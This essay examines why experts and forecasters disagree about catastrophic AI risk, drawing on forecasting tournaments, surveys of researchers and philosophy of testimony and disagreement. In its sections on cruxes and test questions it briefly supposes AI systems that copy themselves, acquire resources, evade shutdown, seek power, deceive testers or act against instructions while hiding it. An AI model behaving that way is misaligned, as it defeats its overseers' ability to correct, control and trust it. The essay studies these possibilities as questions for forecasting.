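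Gebru and Torres argue that the seven TESCREAL ideologies share members, donors, a belief that AGI will bring either paradise or extinction, and an ancestry that runs through transhumanism to twentieth-century eugenics. They concede that not everyone who works on AGI holds these views. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises the evidence, which comes from writings by leading figures, investigative reporting on who funds whom, and histories of eugenics.

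The theory is better at explaining why people think AGI matters than why some of them fear it. Brennan points out that the supposed bundle includes both Yudkowsky, who wants to stop AI research because he expects AGI to kill everyone, and Andreessen, who wants to speed it up. Both assume, among other things, that human minds are not unique and that AI will largely determine the future. Those assumptions could predict strong feelings about AI, but they evidently don't determine whether someone fears AI or welcomes it. Published researchers who thought AGI was inevitable were similarly split.

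Brennan also objects that Torres treats people who accept one of the seven ideas as if they accepted them all, although many effective altruists worry about AI without being transhumanists. Brennan thinks the real disagreement is about facts, because whether someone worries about AI more than climate change depends on whether they think AI could cause extinction within 30 years.

Longtermism gives people a reason to care more about a 1% chance of extinction, but no reason to raise their estimate to 5%. It could still affect who works in AI safety, because people who care about the distant future have more reason to study extinction risk.

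Ideology is also unlikely to explain all the concern among AI researchers. More than a third of the published researchers in the AI Impacts survey gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, and it seems very unlikely that most of them belonged to these movements. They might have picked up the ideas indirectly, though. A survey could ask the same researchers how far they accept each of the seven ideologies and how likely they think extinction is.

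People can reject the ideologies and still worry about catastrophe. Brennan quotes Torres, who rejects them, as writing that if advanced technologies keep developing at the current rate, a global catastrophe is "almost certainly a matter of when rather than if".

### The politics of technology founders

In February 2017 the political scientists David Broockman and Neil Malhotra and the journalist Gregory Ferenstein surveyed technology founders. They drew their sample from Crunchbase, a database of companies, according to Crooked Timber's *Silicon Valley Liberal-tarians*. Brookings' *A deeper look at Silicon Valley's long-term politics* reports that more than 600 founders took part and that they largely supported the Democrats and redistribution.

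*Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites* (Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra, 2018) argues that leaders in one industry can share unusual political views partly because they share underlying predispositions. The technology entrepreneurs it surveyed were more conservative on regulation than most Republicans, according to an interview with two of the researchers published by the Stanford Graduate School of Business. Good Authority reports that 74% of the entrepreneurs wanted labour unions to have less influence, compared with 33% of Democrats among the public. A majority of the entrepreneurs agreed that government should leave markets fairly free and then redistribute the wealth generously.

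Such views might predict what founders want done about AI better than they predict how dangerous founders think it is, since someone who distrusts regulators may expect a licensing law to make things worse. But the survey predates ChatGPT by more than five years, and founders' politics may have changed since.

No published survey seems to compare technologists' party or ideology with their estimates of catastrophic risk. Bao, Calice and Brossard studied scientists, but their study concerned general attitudes to AI. Most of the alignment researchers surveyed by Berg and colleagues were progressive, but this doesn't show that progressives worry more, because other AI researchers may be just as progressive.

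### Cultural cognition

Kahan's explanation of the white male effect is part of a broader theory called cultural cognition, which holds that people tend to judge dangers in line with the values of their group. A person can rarely do much about a danger alone, so they have more to gain from fitting in than from being right about it.

Three of Kahan's studies of the American public suggest how this could work in AI:

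- In a 2009 experiment on nanotechnology, which most participants knew little about, people with different values held similar views until they read balanced information about its risks and benefits. They then moved apart.
- In 2011, participants read about scientists with excellent credentials and judged whether each was an expert. They were more likely to say yes when the scientist's position on a risk matched the one common in their own cultural group.
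- A 2012 study found that people with different values disagreed most about climate change when they were good with numbers and knew a lot of science.

If AI researchers behave like Kahan's participants, their technical skill won't protect them from group influence, and teaching them more about AI safety could widen their disagreement. But those participants were members of the public, who lose little by being wrong about nanotechnology, while AI researchers work in a profession that at least sometimes rewards accuracy. The groups that influence researchers may also be professional ones, such as a safety nonprofit or a university department, rather than political parties.

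### Joining, persuasion and deference

A community can come to agree in three ways. People may join because they already agree, members may persuade one another with arguments, or members may adopt the opinions of people they trust. All three lead to agreement, but each leaves different evidence.

| | Joining | Persuasion | Deference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views before joining | Already concerned | Often unconcerned | Often unconcerned |
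| Views after joining | Change little | Change after meeting an argument | Move towards those of respected members |
| Reasons members give | Reasons they had before they joined | The argument that convinced them | Often the names of people they trust |
| Response when a respected member changes their mind without saying why | Little | Little | Others follow |
| Response when someone refutes a central argument | Depends on their own reasons | Concern falls | Little, until respected members react |

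There is some evidence for each. The summit's organisers assumed that people join because they are already worried. Gates's interviews suggest that arguments can persuade some researchers, since half of those who replied to a follow-up months later said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs.

The evidence for deference is more anecdotal. One person in the field recalled putting the probability of some outcomes at 65% in an earlier survey and feeling uneasy because he expected reputable colleagues to say 10%. He gave his real answer, but others might not. Insiders can also be wrong about what their colleagues think. Bensinger had predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five organisations would give more than a 10% chance to a drastic loss caused by unsolved technical problems. In his survey, 11 of 19 (58%) did.

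The summit survey offers mixed evidence of deference. Attendees' answers on extinction or disempowerment varied too widely for them all to have copied the same number. They agreed much more closely about when AGI would arrive. Half of them gave a year between 2031 and 2036 as the point by which it had a 50% chance of existing. Deference could explain that agreement, but so could shared evidence, or the tendency of people who expect AGI much later to choose other careers.

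A community's size is weaker evidence for its views when members defer to leaders. If 100 people estimate a risk independently, each with the same typical error, averaging their answers cuts that error to a tenth. If the 100 people instead copy five leaders, 20 to each, the average of their answers is the average of the leaders' answers. Even if the leaders judge independently, with the same typical error, averaging cuts that error only to about 45% of its original size.

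Most people would probably mix their own judgment with their leaders'. If each of the 100 gives a weight *w* to the average of the five leaders' views and the rest to their own, then together they are worth this many independent judgments:

1 ÷ (*w*² ÷ 5 + (1 − *w*)² ÷ 100)

With *w* = 0.5, the answer is about 19, and with *w* = 0.8, it is about 8. It may still make sense for each member to defer, because the average of five people's views is usually more accurate than one person's. But deferring misleads outsiders who count 100 experts and assume that each has examined the question separately.

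Persuasion can also reduce the number of independent judgments, because people convinced by the same essay will share any mistake in it. If the errors of any two members of a community correlate at 0.2, the judgments of 100 members are equivalent to 100 ÷ (1 + 99 × 0.2), or about 4.8, independent judgments, and those of 1,000 members to about 5. The same applies to sceptics who learned from the same professors that talk of AGI is hype.

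When people join a community because they already agree with its views, their judgments may be independent, but the community leaves out everyone who reached a different conclusion. If 10,000 people consider the case for concern and the 100 who find it most convincing form a group, its members will be unanimous even though 99% of those who considered the case did not join.

A reader of Bensinger's results suggested measuring deference by asking people for two estimates, one based only on their own understanding of the arguments and one that also takes account of what others believe. He expected the second estimates to vary less between respondents. Asking respondents to name the people who had most influenced their views would show whether they were all influenced by the same few people.

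## Forecasting records as a test of who is right

A record of past predictions seems a fairer test of a view than the number of people who share it. If worried people have predicted AI better than unworried people, others have some reason to take the worry more seriously. So far, the more worried groups have predicted more accurately how fast AI would improve. But people who forecast well in general don't give higher or lower estimates of long-run risk than people who forecast badly. The results so far also provide little evidence about whether powerful AI will be dangerous.

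### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, it brought together 89 experts and 80 superforecasters. The superforecasters had top records in earlier forecasting tournaments, usually on geopolitical questions. Over four stages, the organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and written arguments that helped others forecast better.

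Months of argument produced little agreement between AI experts and superforecasters. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the figures were 12% and 2.13%. Experts also gave higher probabilities than superforecasters for extinction from nuclear war and biological threats, but the gap was widest for AI.

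The two groups disagreed much less about the near future. Experts expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and superforecasters expected it in 2035.

The experts were not a typical sample of AI researchers. Some were well-published researchers at leading laboratories, but others were generalists who study existential risk at think tanks. One participant complained that he had noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise. Their 3% is still below the 5% median that AI Impacts found among published researchers, though those researchers were asked about permanent disempowerment as well as extinction.

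### Who was closer on AI

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability each group had assigned to what actually happened on four measures of AI progress:

| What happened | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
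| AI's score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| AI's score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts did better, but both groups did badly. A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the probability and the outcome, counting an event that happened as 1 and one that didn't as 0. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible scores 1. If each row is treated as a yes-or-no question, the experts' average score is 0.58 and the superforecasters' is 0.82, compared with 0.25 for someone who answered 50% every time.

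The experts' lead on the four questions is also weaker evidence than it seems. Rapid improvement in language models raised the scores on every test, so the experts may have made one good prediction rather than four.

Experts did worse than superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Both groups overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, and experts did so by more. Perhaps specialists tend to expect fast progress in their own field, which happened to be right for AI and wrong for climate technology. If so, the AI experts' scores overstate their foresight.

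### General accuracy and long-run risk

Across all resolved questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was only 0.18 standard deviations and could easily be due to chance. The tournament results therefore give no reason to trust the superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk more than the experts' estimates.

The Forecasting Research Institute also measured how individual participants' short-run accuracy correlated with their estimates of long-run risks. The correlations were all close to zero. With 169 people, a correlation measured at zero has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.15 to 0.15, so a weak link could exist in either direction, but a strong one is unlikely.

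This result is compatible with the experts' better record on AI, because most of the 38 questions covered other topics, such as nuclear weapons and renewable energy. People who did well on the AI questions alone may have been more worried about AI, but the four closely related outcomes on those questions would be a poor measure of anyone's skill.

Many of the questions also favoured people who expected little to change. Participants easily beat a sample of the educated public, but the typical participant failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. The rules did well because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. Expecting little change led to bad forecasts about AI, but it could still earn a forecaster a good overall score.

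### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues ran a smaller study to find out why the two sides had not converged. They recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. They also recruited 11 concerned participants, including AI safety researchers, whom they expected to put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10%. The study used adversarial collaboration, in which each side has to describe the other's position fairly and the two sides work together to find evidence that would change their minds.

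The study defined an existential catastrophe as either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. The debate contributed little to this small convergence, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates credited policy responses to AI. At the time, GPT-4 had just come out and governments were starting to pay attention to AI.

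Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31, and by the end each side could summarise the other's best arguments well. This is evidence that knowing the case for concern isn't enough to make sceptics worry. But these sceptics had already heard months of argument in the tournament and kept their forecasts below 1%, so they were probably harder to persuade than most people.

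Participants and organisers proposed about 250 possible "cruxes", near-term events that would change people's estimates of the risk. They turned the best into forecasting questions, mostly about events by 2030. The crux expected to reduce disagreement most was whether METR, a group that tests AI for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude that leading AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown.

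For a typical pair, the sceptic started at 0.2% and the concerned participant at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If the testers found these abilities, the two would move to 0.22% and 30.5%, a gap of 30.3 points. If they didn't, the gap would be 19.2 points. Combining the pair's own forecasts gives the finding a 22.2% chance, so the expected gap is

0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 points.

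The best crux would therefore remove about one point of the disagreement, or 5.35% on the study's logarithmic measure. Most of that reduction would come from the concerned person becoming less worried if the testers found nothing alarming. If the testers did find the abilities, the two people would disagree more than before.

For each group, the most informative question was whether people like them would change their minds by 2030. Sceptics would take the risk more seriously if the median superforecaster's estimate of extinction risk reached 5%. Concerned participants would become less concerned if at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates, but this wouldn't change the median sceptic's view. Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that participants saw such changes as a sign of new evidence and weren't simply planning to follow their peers.

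### Different pictures of the long run

The two groups disagreed more about when AI would do great harm than about whether it ever would. A survey during the project covered a broader set of bad outcomes: extinction caused by AI, the loss of half the population, or a severe fall in human well-being. The table gives the median probabilities, which need not add up to 100%.

| When AI first causes one of these outcomes | Concerned | Sceptics |
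|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

Both groups thought it very likely that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains of cognitive work by 2100 (90% among sceptics, 88% among the concerned). But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. Sceptics thought that some important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that society might decide not to use powerful AI widely.

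Estimates for the year 3023 mostly reflect the forecasters' general outlook. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that there is no evidence anyone can forecast technological change well that far ahead. But the answers suggest that much of the dispute is about how quickly intelligence leads to power, which a test of mathematical ability can't settle.

The groups also started from different defaults. According to one concerned participant, sceptics list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out and multiply their probabilities, while concerned people list the things that must go right for humanity to survive. With five such things, each with a 50% chance, the chance of extinction is about 3% if all five must go wrong for humanity to die out, and about 97% if all five must go right for it to survive. Neither list is obviously correct, and the choice between them can matter more than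 any individual probability.

A reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* saw the sceptics' resistance as a strong sign that the case for concern is weak. He wrote that long, complicated arguments about the future usually turn out wrong, and that superforecasters had less to lose than safety researchers by changing their minds. This is reasonable, but the superforecasters' expectation of gradual change has led them to forecast AI poorly so far. Another reader suggested that concerned people rely on theory because they have to explain why the future will differ from the past.

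### A larger panel in 2026

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the same institute began in 2025, regularly surveys several hundred experts, about 60 superforecasters and over 1,000 members of the public. Its experts include computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people who work in the AI industry. In the first three surveys, these groups gave similar forecasts. Only 7.8% of the comparisons between them showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 5%. The public usually expected slower progress than the experts did.

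The panel's early forecasts for 2030 varied widely. On average, experts expected 23% of the panel to say in 2030 that the world most resembled a rapid-progress scenario, and 28% to choose a slow-progress one. The institute first presented these figures as the probabilities of each scenario, but corrected the wording after readers pointed out that the experts had predicted shares of a vote.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the panel's survey of May and June 2026. Experts were asked about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. They gave one answer for a world where AI is only a capable assistant in 2030, and another for a world where it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

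| Median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

By this reckoning, errors about the speed of AI progress do affect risk estimates. An expert who accepts the table's figures for 2100 and thinks the two scenarios equally likely should put the risk at 6%, then raise it to 10% if progress turns out to be rapid. Forecasters explained that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt.

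The 12% from the 2022 tournament's experts is higher than even the rapid-progress figure, though the threshold for a catastrophe was almost the same. The difference probably comes more from who took part than from a fall in concern, because the tournament had recruited specialists in existential risk.

Superforecasters gave a 70% chance that AI would cause a smaller disaster, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, by 2050, compared with 62% among experts and 35% among the public. Their scepticism in 2022 was evidently more about how much harm AI would cause than whether it would cause any.

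### Eighteen months of forecasts

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts from the previous year and a half. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, since what they promised within six months tended to take six to eighteen.

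| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on the programming test LiveCodeBench Pro | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
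| AI solves an unsolved problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems | Published AI researchers (median, late 2024): about 2054 | OpenAI published an AI solution to one in September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the first two measures were higher than most, so the typical forecaster missed by even more. *AI 2027*, a scenario many readers thought extreme when it appeared, was among the most accurate predictions. By Todd's account, events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as the scenario described.

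Todd has a stake in the result, because in March 2025 he argued for a significant chance of AGI by 2030. But he reports his own errors in detail, and most of the outcomes are easy to check. A more serious limitation is that all the forecasts cover one short period in which progress sped up, so anyone who habitually predicted fast progress would have looked accurate. Company leaders also had an advantage, since they decide what their companies build and see it before anyone else.

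Most forecasters correctly expected that AI would have no large effects on growth or employment by now. The sceptics in the 2023 study had argued that powerful technology takes a long time to change the world, and that argument has held up better so far than forecasts of test scores.

The surprise in mathematics also shows that capabilities can have little bearing on the dispute about risk. In 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues asked about AI solving novel mathematical problems by 2030. Sceptics gave this a 20% chance, compared with 10% among concerned participants. If it happened, the median sceptic would put the risk of existential catastrophe at 0.12%, and the median concerned participant would put it at 20%, slightly below their initial estimate.

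### Equal scores and different estimates

Underestimating what AI can do is not the same as underestimating how dangerous it is. Suppose two forecasters have given identical probabilities for every AI benchmark since 2022, so their scores are equal. One has a P(doom) of 1% and the other of 30%. They might have reached these figures as follows, with each row assuming that the rows above it come true:

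| Premise | First forecaster | Second forecaster | Do benchmark scores test it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI surpasses people at nearly all mental work by 2100 | 90% | 90% | Partly |
| It develops goals that conflict with human survival | 20% | 60% | No |
| People fail to notice and stop it in time | 20% | 70% | No |
| The result is extinction, not a lesser disaster | 30% | 80% | No |
| All four | 1% | 30% | |

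The two forecasters agree on the only premise that benchmarks test. If rapid progress leads both to assign that premise a probability of 99%, their total risk estimates become 1.2% and 33%. Each is then a little more worried, but they disagree about as much as before.

Fast progress could also raise the probability of the third premise by leaving people less time to react. If the first forecaster doubles their estimate for that premise to 40% and the second raises theirs to 80%, their totals become 2.4% and 38%. Both have good reason to update, but their shared record still doesn't show whose view of AI's goals was better.

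Humanity's survival over the next few years won't settle the matter either. If each forecaster spreads the risk evenly over 75 years, the first gives a 99.9% chance of surviving the next five years and the second gives 97.7%, so five years of survival would only slightly favour the first. Extinction would favour the second, but nobody would be left to score the forecasts.

### Events that could separate the two sides

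An event is most useful as a test if the two sides disagree about how likely it is but agree about what it would mean. The 2023 study reports participants' answers on both points. The median concerned participant initially put the risk of existential catastrophe at 25%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.1%.

| Event by 2030 | Chance it happens: concerned | Chance it happens: sceptics | Risk if it happens: concerned | Risk if it happens: sceptics |
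|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers conclude that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% |
| Developers try to disable a costly AI system after it seeks power | 30% | 5% | 30% | 0.2% |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 3% | 6% | 0.1% |
| Most people who have studied the alignment problem carefully agree on a solution in theory | 5% | 5% | 2% | 0.1% |

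The first event is the best test of the four. Concerned participants thought it 25 times as likely as sceptics did, so if it happened, it would be strong evidence against the sceptics' view of how soon AI would have dangerous abilities. The median sceptic's estimate of the risk would then rise tenfold to 1%. That would still be far below the concerned group's 25%, because an AI able to evade shutdown might never want to kill anyone, or might fail if it tried.

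Explosive economic growth would be a poor test, even though the groups disagreed sharply about how likely it was. The median concerned participant gave a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, compared with 2% for the median sceptic. But ten of the 22 participants said such growth would raise their estimate of the risk, eight said it would lower it, and four said it would make no difference. Some thought it would show that people could control powerful AI, while others thought it would be a sign that more dangerous systems were coming.

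A moderately large AI disaster wouldn't show whether experts or superforecasters are right, since both groups on the 2026 panel already expect one by 2050. Government action is also hard to interpret. In June 2026 the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. A sceptic could cite this as evidence that governments respond to dangerous technology, but a worried forecaster could reply that the government acted only after the models' release.

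More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. But this question is also about capability, so it wouldn't test the premises that the two forecasters in the example disagree about.

Better questions would concern AI's goals and people's control over them. Forecasters with high and low estimates of catastrophic risk could predict how often the next generation of models will act against clear instructions during real work, and how often developers will catch this before it causes harm outside the company. If such behaviour became rarer as models grew more capable, even under independent tests designed to catch models that hide it, that would be some evidence for the less worried forecasters' view. It would favour the more worried forecasters if the behaviour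 became more common or harder to detect.

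## What the cause of a belief says about its truth

People on both sides of the AI debate often explain why their opponents hold their views instead of answering them. A critic might say that company staff warn of extinction because it makes their products seem powerful, or that safety researchers worry because all their friends do. Some of these explanations may well be accurate, but whether they are evidence about the risk depends on how likely the same people would have been to say the same thing if the risk were different.

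### The genetic fallacy

The genetic fallacy is rejecting a claim because of where it came from. A student may have started worrying about AI only because her boyfriend did, and an engineer may have stopped worrying when he took a well-paid job, but neither fact settles whether AI is dangerous.

Some causes of a belief are also good reasons for it. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, gives the example of believing that his friend Tom's new baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. The memory both causes the belief and supports it. Similarly, if a researcher worries about AI because she spent a year testing models that deceived her, that experience is also evidence for her worry, whereas an anxious personality would cause the worry without supporting it.

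Even a cause of the second kind doesn't automatically discredit a belief. Joshua White argues in *The epistemology of enculturation* that the influence of a person's culture or community isn't enough to make a belief irrational, even if the person knows about that influence.

A stronger argument depends on whether the belief has any connection to the facts. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, imagines someone sitting in a parked car with her eyes closed while a man nearby describes the make and colour of each passing car. She opens her eyes and sees that he is wearing a blindfold and isn't facing the traffic. She no longer has any reason to believe his descriptions, because he would have said much the same whatever drove past.

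A debunking argument is an argument that a person would hold a belief whether or not it were true. If the argument is right, the fact that they hold the belief is not evidence for or against it. For example, if a blindfolded man says a red car is passing, his saying so doesn't make it more or less likely that one is. Likewise, proving that every warning about AI was worthless as evidence would not show that AI is safe.

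### How much a statement should change a reader's mind

Most people are better connected to the facts than the man in the blindfold, so their statements usually count for something. The likelihood ratio measures how much. It is the probability that a person would make a statement if it were true, divided by the probability that they would make it if it were false. Multiplying the odds of a claim by this ratio gives the new odds:

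new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The numbers in the following examples are invented. Suppose a reader is 10% confident (odds of 1 to 9) that the claim "the risk is high" is true. This 10% is her confidence in the claim, not her P(doom). A member of a worried community then tells her that the risk is high. A member would say this with a probability of 0.8 if the claim were true and 0.6 if it were false, because most members would say it either way. Hearing it therefore multiplies her odds by 0.8 ÷ 0.6 = 1.33, which raises her confidence only to about 13%.

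An employee who could lose money or a career by giving the same warning might give it with a probability of 0.3 if it were true and 0.05 if it were false. The employee is less likely than the community member to warn in either case, but the employee's warning is six times as likely if it is true, so it raises the reader's probability to 40%. This is why testimony against the speaker's own interest can be so persuasive.

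The same employee's reassurance is much weaker evidence. If every employee who doesn't warn says the risk is low, the probability of hearing this is 0.7 when the risk is high and 0.95 when it isn't high. Hearing it lowers the reader's probability that the risk is high only from 10% to about 8%.

| Speaker and statement | Chance of saying it if the risk is high | Chance of saying it if not | Likelihood ratio | New probability |
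|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community member: "high" | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.33 | 13% |
| Community member: "low" | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 5% |
| Employee who loses by warning: "high" | 0.3 | 0.05 | 6 | 40% |
| Employee who loses by warning: "low" | 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.74 | 8% |
| Employee who gains by warning: "high" | 0.95 | 0.7 | 1.36 | 13% |
| Employee who gains by warning: "low" | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.17 | 2% |

Such testimony can be rare in medical research. Goldman cites a 1999 study of reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of reports sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. An unfavourable report paid for by a drug company therefore deserves attention. The gap doesn't prove bias by itself, though, since companies may have paid for studies of more promising drugs.

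The employee's warning could be much weaker evidence than 40% suggests, because a willingness to lose money doesn't rule out sincere error. If the company's culture had convinced so many staff that an employee would warn with a probability of 0.2 even when the risk was not high, the ratio would fall from 6 to 1.5, and the reader's probability that the risk is high would be only 14%.

The other problem is that the 40% figure assumes the reader picked an employee first and then learned what that person thought. In a company of 1,000 people, about 300 would give the warning if the risk were high, and about 50 would if it were not. She therefore learns almost nothing from hearing that somebody at the company has given the warning, because that was nearly certain either way. She would learn far more from the share of employees who give it.

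### Reversing the incentive

Critics who call the warnings marketing think AI company employees gain by giving them. If these critics are right, the employee's warning raises the reader's probability to only 13% (last two rows of the table), instead of 40%.

But the critics must then apply the same calculation to reassurances. If company staff gain from alarm, a staff member who says the risk is low is speaking against their own interest, and the reader's probability should fall to about 2%. Critics can't dismiss the warnings as marketing and also dismiss the reassurances as complacency from people with shares to protect, unless they claim that staff would say the same things whatever the truth, which is a much stronger claim than that staff are biased.

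A reader may not know whether an employee gains by warning or by reassuring, since AI companies can benefit from both. Suppose she thinks the two kinds of employee are equally common. The probability of a warning is then 0.625 if the risk is high and 0.375 if it isn't, a ratio of 1.67, so after hearing a warning she should put the probability that the risk is high at about 16%. This is much closer to 13% than to 40% because employees who gain by warning warn far more often, so a warning probably came from one of them.

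Warnings are therefore most informative when the speaker clearly stands to lose something by giving them. Jacob Coxon's resignation shortly before his Anthropic shares vested is better evidence than an Anthropic employee's signature on a letter that the chief executive had also signed. The same applies to reassurances. A safety researcher who announces that the danger is smaller than she thought may be putting her funding at risk, so her reassurance should count for more than that of someone who never worried.

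### Ten statements from one source

If ten members of the worried community each reached their view independently, the reader could multiply their likelihood ratios. The product of ten ratios of 1.33 is about 18, which would raise her probability from 10% to 66%. If nine of them are repeating the tenth, only one ratio counts, and her probability should rise only to 13%.

Goldman proves this by splitting the evidence from two people into two parts. For a leader and a follower who both say the risk is high, the combined ratio is

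(chance the leader says it if true ÷ chance if false) × (chance the follower agrees if true ÷ chance if false)

where the second part assumes that the leader has already spoken. A blind follower agrees with a probability of 1 in both cases, so the second part is 1 ÷ 1 and adds nothing. The same is true of a follower who agrees only 80% of the time, as long as it is 80% whether the leader is right or wrong. Followers add evidence only if they are better at agreeing with a correct leader than with a mistaken one.

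Followers who check the leader's reasoning can add evidence, even if they would never have thought of the idea themselves. Suppose the nine followers check separately, and each agrees with a probability of 0.9 if the leader is right and 0.8 if the leader is wrong. The combined likelihood ratio is then about 3.8, and the reader's probability that the leader is right rises to 30%.

The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that we should treat experts' opinions as independent unless we have evidence that they aren't. Goldman replied that this is a poor starting assumption because people in the same field are so often influenced by the same third person. His reply fits AI safety, where many researchers credit Eliezer Yudkowsky with drawing them into the field. A large group of experts can also be less convincing than a small one. Goldman says he would not tell a layperson to believe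 creationists even if they outnumbered evolutionary scientists.

### Doubting one's own beliefs

People can also discover awkward explanations for their own beliefs. In 1961, the philosopher G. A. Cohen chose to study at Oxford instead of Harvard. He later noticed that Oxford students of his generation tended to accept a distinction in the philosophy of language that Harvard students tended to reject, although both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen accepted the distinction, and he was disturbed that he probably would not have accepted it if he had gone to Harvard.

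In *Irrelevant Influences*, Vavova (2016) asks when learning what influenced a belief should make someone less confident in it. She defines an irrelevant influence as something that affected a person's belief but has no bearing on whether the belief is true. Nearly every belief has such influences, so they can't all be grounds for doubt.

In one of her examples, you read data suggesting that pets help elderly patients, and you find it convincing. The experimenters then tell you that they secretly primed half the participants to find it convincing, and that they can't say which half you were in. You now have to judge how likely you are to be mistaken without relying on your belief about pets or the arguments for it. It would be silly to reason that the data shows pets do help, so you must have been lucky enough not to be primed.

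Invented numbers can illustrate how much confidence you should lose. Suppose the data would convince 90% of unprimed people if pets helped and 20% if they didn't, and would convince all primed people either way. If you started out 50% confident that pets help and knew you were unprimed, finding the data convincing should raise you to 82%. If there was an even chance that you were primed, it should raise you to only 61%.

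Vavova distinguishes this from the mere possibility of error. The experimenters might also have been primed at some point, but they have no particular reason to think so. She argues that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken.

The rule applies easily to AI researchers. A graduate might choose between two equally good research groups because one is nearer the sea. Nearly everyone in the group she joins comes to think catastrophic risk is high, while nearly everyone in the other comes to think it is low. At least one group must be leading its students to a false belief, and she has no independent reason to think it is the other one. She should therefore become less confident in her view, and so should a student in the sceptical group.

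She could keep more of her confidence if she knew that the other group had a charismatic professor whom nobody dared to contradict, while her own supervisors encouraged dissent. This reason to trust her group wouldn't depend on its conclusion about AI. She couldn't use her belief that the risk is high as evidence that her group is the better one.

White thinks cases like Cohen's trouble us because other intelligent people disagree. Vavova replies that the worry can arise even when nobody disagrees, for example if a dictator has brainwashed everyone. If AI companies employed every expert on AI, the experts might agree completely, but we would still have reason to wonder whether their employers had influenced them.

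### When equals disagree

Sometimes neither side has any obvious bias, and the disagreement itself is the only sign that someone has made a mistake. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, imagines two friends who watch a horse race and consider themselves equally good judges. One is confident that horse A won, and the other is equally confident that horse B did. Elga argues that each should think their own judgment is 50% likely to be right.

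His main argument is that if the two friends favoured their own judgment, each could conclude that they were the better judge merely from noticing that they disagreed. Suppose one friend is 70% confident of being right whenever they disagree. After 20 disagreements, she should be about 95% sure that she has been right more often than he has, even though neither has learned the result of a single race.

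The equal weight view, as Elga calls it, allows for differences in circumstances. If one friend can't think straight in hot weather and the day was hot, the other can reasonably trust her own judgment more. If two people split a modest restaurant bill and one gets $28 each while the other gets $280, the first can be confident that the second has made a mistake. But the reasons for trusting one person more have to be independent of the disputed reasoning. A researcher who thinks extinction is likely can't give a sceptic's judgment less weight just because the sceptic thinks it is unlikely.

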